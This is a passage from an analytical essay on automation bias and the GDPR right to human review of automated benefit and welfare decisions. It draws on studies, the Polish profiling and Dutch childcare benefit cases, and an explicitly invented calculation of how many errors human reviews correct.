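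In a University of Washington experiment presented in October 2025, people followed biased advice much more closely. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 528 people in the United States screened applicants for 16 jobs with simulated AI recommendations, and their choices mirrored the AI's racial bias even when it was moderate. Even people who rated the AI as poor shifted their decisions by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions with severe bias, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Biased advice changed people's decisions in both experiments, but how closely they followed it differed too much to predict what would happen in a benefits office.

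Language models can also produce arguments for their answers. In an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants judged a language model's answers, some of which were wrong. Those who saw no arguments were right 69% of the time, less often than the model alone. Those who saw arguments did better when the model was wrong.

This is more encouraging than the older research on explanations. One possible reason is that a reviewer can check the claims in an argument, whereas a list of weighted factors, like the one the Joint Research Centre showed its participants, may only make the result look well founded. These participants were not officials either.

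### Caseworkers with real cases

Studies of child protection offer better evidence about trained staff. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined an American agency where software had shown staff some miscalculated risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, and Green acknowledges that they overrode many of the errors. Staff knew what the caller had reported about the child, which could make a wrong score look implausible.

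*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people and programs can work well together. It reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. The teams have only minutes for each family and send an investigator in about 30% of cases. For a random selection of families, they could also consult a program that rated from 1 to 20 a child's risk of entering foster care within two years. They were free to ignore the score, and consulted it in at least 73% of these decisions.

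Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when the teams had the program for their families. The teams did not investigate more families overall, nor did they simply choose those with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that, with the score, they did not have to search through old records and could concentrate on information the program lacked, such as recent changes in the family. The gap in harm between disadvantaged and other children also halved, but this result was not statistically significant.

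Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the program made better decisions than the program would have made alone. They could not test this directly because the law and practical constraints ruled out letting the program decide. The trial is evidence against Green's general pessimism, but it measured children's health, not how many wrong scores the teams caught, so it does not show how well a benefits office would correct errors. A caseworker who reviews refusals alone cannot discuss them with colleagues and may know only what the program has already processed.

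Results also differ between individual decision-makers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges in one trial followed a program's recommendations 70% of the time, and that some judges in another study outperformed the algorithm. An authority could therefore benefit from testing which of its reviewers reliably correct errors, for instance by giving them files with known mistakes.

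There is less evidence about language models in casework. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models it tested could help trace themes through a case but could not reliably identify notes about the family's goals, especially in complex cases. Newer models may do better. The study recommends that caseworkers keep making the decisions, but it does not show that they would notice a model's omissions. A caseworker who reads only the notes a model selects cannot tell that an important one is missing.

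Researchers generally know more about how people behave in experiments than about systems in daily use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, states that evidence on how public-sector AI behaves within organisations is limited. Two older cases from Poland and the Netherlands show why the working environment matters.

### Polish job centres and Dutch childcare benefits

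In 2014 Poland introduced a program that used 24 pieces of information, including age, gender and disability, to assign unemployed people to one of three profiles. The profile determined what support they could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Job centres spent most of their resources on the second group and had little to offer the third.

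Clerks could change the profile that the program had calculated, but they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most lacked the time to consider the result in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

An agreement rate like this does not show how many errors the clerks missed, but their reasons for not intervening suggest they missed some. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and also potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work.

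The figure may also understate the clerks' influence. They entered interview answers by choosing from fixed options, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who chose a more favourable option could change the profile without overriding it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised staff to hide the questionnaire and answer options from unemployed people, so they could not easily check these choices.

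The law gave unemployed people no right to challenge the computer's result or demand human intervention. Pressure for change came largely from organisations outside the job centres. The digital rights group Panoptykon obtained the questions and scoring rules, partly by going to court. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament itself should have determined what data the program used. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

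The Dutch tax administration used an algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for checks. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) reports that the algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor and led to wrongful repayment demands between 2013 and 2019. Officials individually reviewed the claims with the highest risk scores, but the system did not show why a family had scored high, so they had to look for something wrong in the file.

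The officials often found a mistake, and the administration applied the rules so strictly that even a small one could cost parents their entire benefit. The highest administrative court accepted this practice until 2019. The harm therefore came partly from a strict rule that people had made, not only from officials trusting a computer too much. A careful reviewer who applied that rule would still have ruined a family. To prevent the harm, someone would have had to question both the rule and the reason the program selected these families.

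Parents could not easily detect discrimination themselves. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) points out that a prejudiced official may reveal the prejudice through behaviour, whereas algorithmic discrimination usually remains invisible to the victim. The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused parents of fraud for a decade, and the full scale of the scandal became clear only after several years of investigation. The government resigned over it in January 2021.

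Similar conditions can arise with newer tools. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that recommends benefits decisions to Dutch caseworkers. According to a public register, the caseworker has the final say. An employee of a civil society organisation who took part in the study objected that the register did not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time and may have to explain to quality control staff why they departed from a recommendation. These pressures could plausibly cause a review to fail, but the study did not measure how often caseworkers miss errors.

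Reviewers can reject most of a program's results, as they did with the matches in the EU's screening of air passengers. Rejecting false matches was part of their job, whereas a Polish clerk who changed a profile risked trouble with a supervisor. However, the passenger figures include only the errors that reviewers noticed.

### An invented calculation

Little is known about how often people ask for a human review of an automated decision, or how often they succeed. General statistics on objections would not show this, because they also include decisions made by officials and cases where the claimant only supplied a missing document. The following figures are therefore invented.

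A benefits office makes 100,000 automated decisions, of which 2% are wrong. Of the 2,000 people affected by an error, 30% (600) ask for a review. The reviewers correct 70% of these cases (420), so 1,580 errors remain.

If 30% of affected people ask for review and reviewers correct 70% of their cases, the office corrects 21% of errors (0.3 × 0.7). The table shows the result of changing one figure at a time.

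| | Errors | People who ask | Errors corrected | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2,000 | 600 | 420 | 1,580 |
| Reviewers correct 80% | 2,000 | 600 | 480 | 1,520 |
| Reviewers correct 100% | 2,000 | 600 | 600 | 1,400 |
| 60% of those affected ask | 2,000 | 1,200 | 840 | 1,160 |
| Only 1% of decisions are wrong | 1,000 | 300 | 210 | 790 |

The 80% in the second row comes from *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on US food benefits. The simulation assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags; it did not measure this rate.

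The program's error rate matters most. Halving it leaves 790 errors, while 86% of those affected would have to request a review to achieve the same result through reviews alone. Within the review procedure, the share of people who ask matters more than the reviewers' accuracy because it has more room to rise. Even perfect reviewers cannot correct the errors affecting the 1,400 people who never contact them. The 30% may be optimistic, because many people do not know about the right and those who receive too much money have little reason to complain.

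The calculation so far leaves out people who request a review of a correct decision. If 2% of the other 98,000 recipients do so, the office receives another 1,960 requests, and fewer than one in four of all requests concerns a real error. If reviewers wrongly change 5% of these 1,960 correct decisions, they create 98 new errors, and the net reduction in errors falls from 420 to 322.

### Does the right give false comfort?

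On these figures, a parliament would be wrong to rely on the right to human intervention as the main protection against a faulty program. An authority might introduce a program with a 2% error rate because people can always ask for a human to review their case, but most of the errors would go uncorrected. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify in writing their use of an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. They could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

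This proposal deals with the error rate, which has the greatest effect in the example, but someone who is wrongly refused by an approved program still needs a person who can correct the decision. The right to human intervention is therefore a poor reason for approving a system, but people need it even when the approval was justified.

Defenders of the right can also reply that it protects human dignity regardless of how many errors it corrects. This is a good argument for having the right, but it does not justify sham reviews, and the right does not protect the dignity of people who have never heard of it.

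Lazcoz and de Hert accept that human intervention is "not a panacea" but argue that it serves to let people contest decisions and to make the controller answer for them. They want to treat it less as an individual right and more as part of the controller's duty to show that it complies with the GDPR. The controller would use its data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's procedure for examining risky processing, to keep checking whether the human contribution is meaningful. This would relieve individuals of some of the burden that Green criticises, because the controller would have to look for weak reviews without waiting for complaints.

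Another reply is that individual challenges reveal errors that affect many others. Suppose that 800 of the 2,000 errors in the example share a cause, such as a misread payslip. With the original figures, reviewers would correct 168 of these one by one. If one review led the office to find the cause and correct all 800, total corrections would rise from 420 to 1,052, which is more than perfect reviewers would achieve by looking only at individual cases.

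The reply depends on what the authority does with a successful complaint. If it treats each error as an isolated case, it gives up much of the value of human review. In the Dutch scandal, the full extent of the harm remained hidden for years, and in Poland it took court proceedings to obtain the scoring rules and establish that the system had no proper legal basis. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* therefore counts public-interest groups, employees and regulators, as well as the people affected, among those who contest AI systems.

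Better working conditions can improve reviews. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites research in which a lower mental workload reduced automation bias, and people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly. But accountability can make reviews less thorough if officials have to justify only their disagreement with the program, as the Polish clerks did. The Austrian employment service planned to monitor agreement too, by checking whether counsellors routinely adopted its program's values, according to NEGZ's *Nach SCHUFA und AMS-Algorithmus*.

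The evidence for training is weaker. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system. Asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the program's suggestion looks more promising, because it has improved results in some experiments. The child protection trial also suggests that a simple score can help if staff know what it is based on and have information of their own to add.

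An authority can test such measures before relying on them. It could put 100 files with known errors among a reviewer's ordinary cases and count how many the reviewer finds, replacing the invented 70% with a measured rate. But even perfect reviewing would raise corrections in the example only from 420 to 600, unless the office also used the reviews to find similar cases. The office could also reach 600 with its existing reviewers if a clearer notice persuaded 43% of those affected to ask for a review, instead of 30%.
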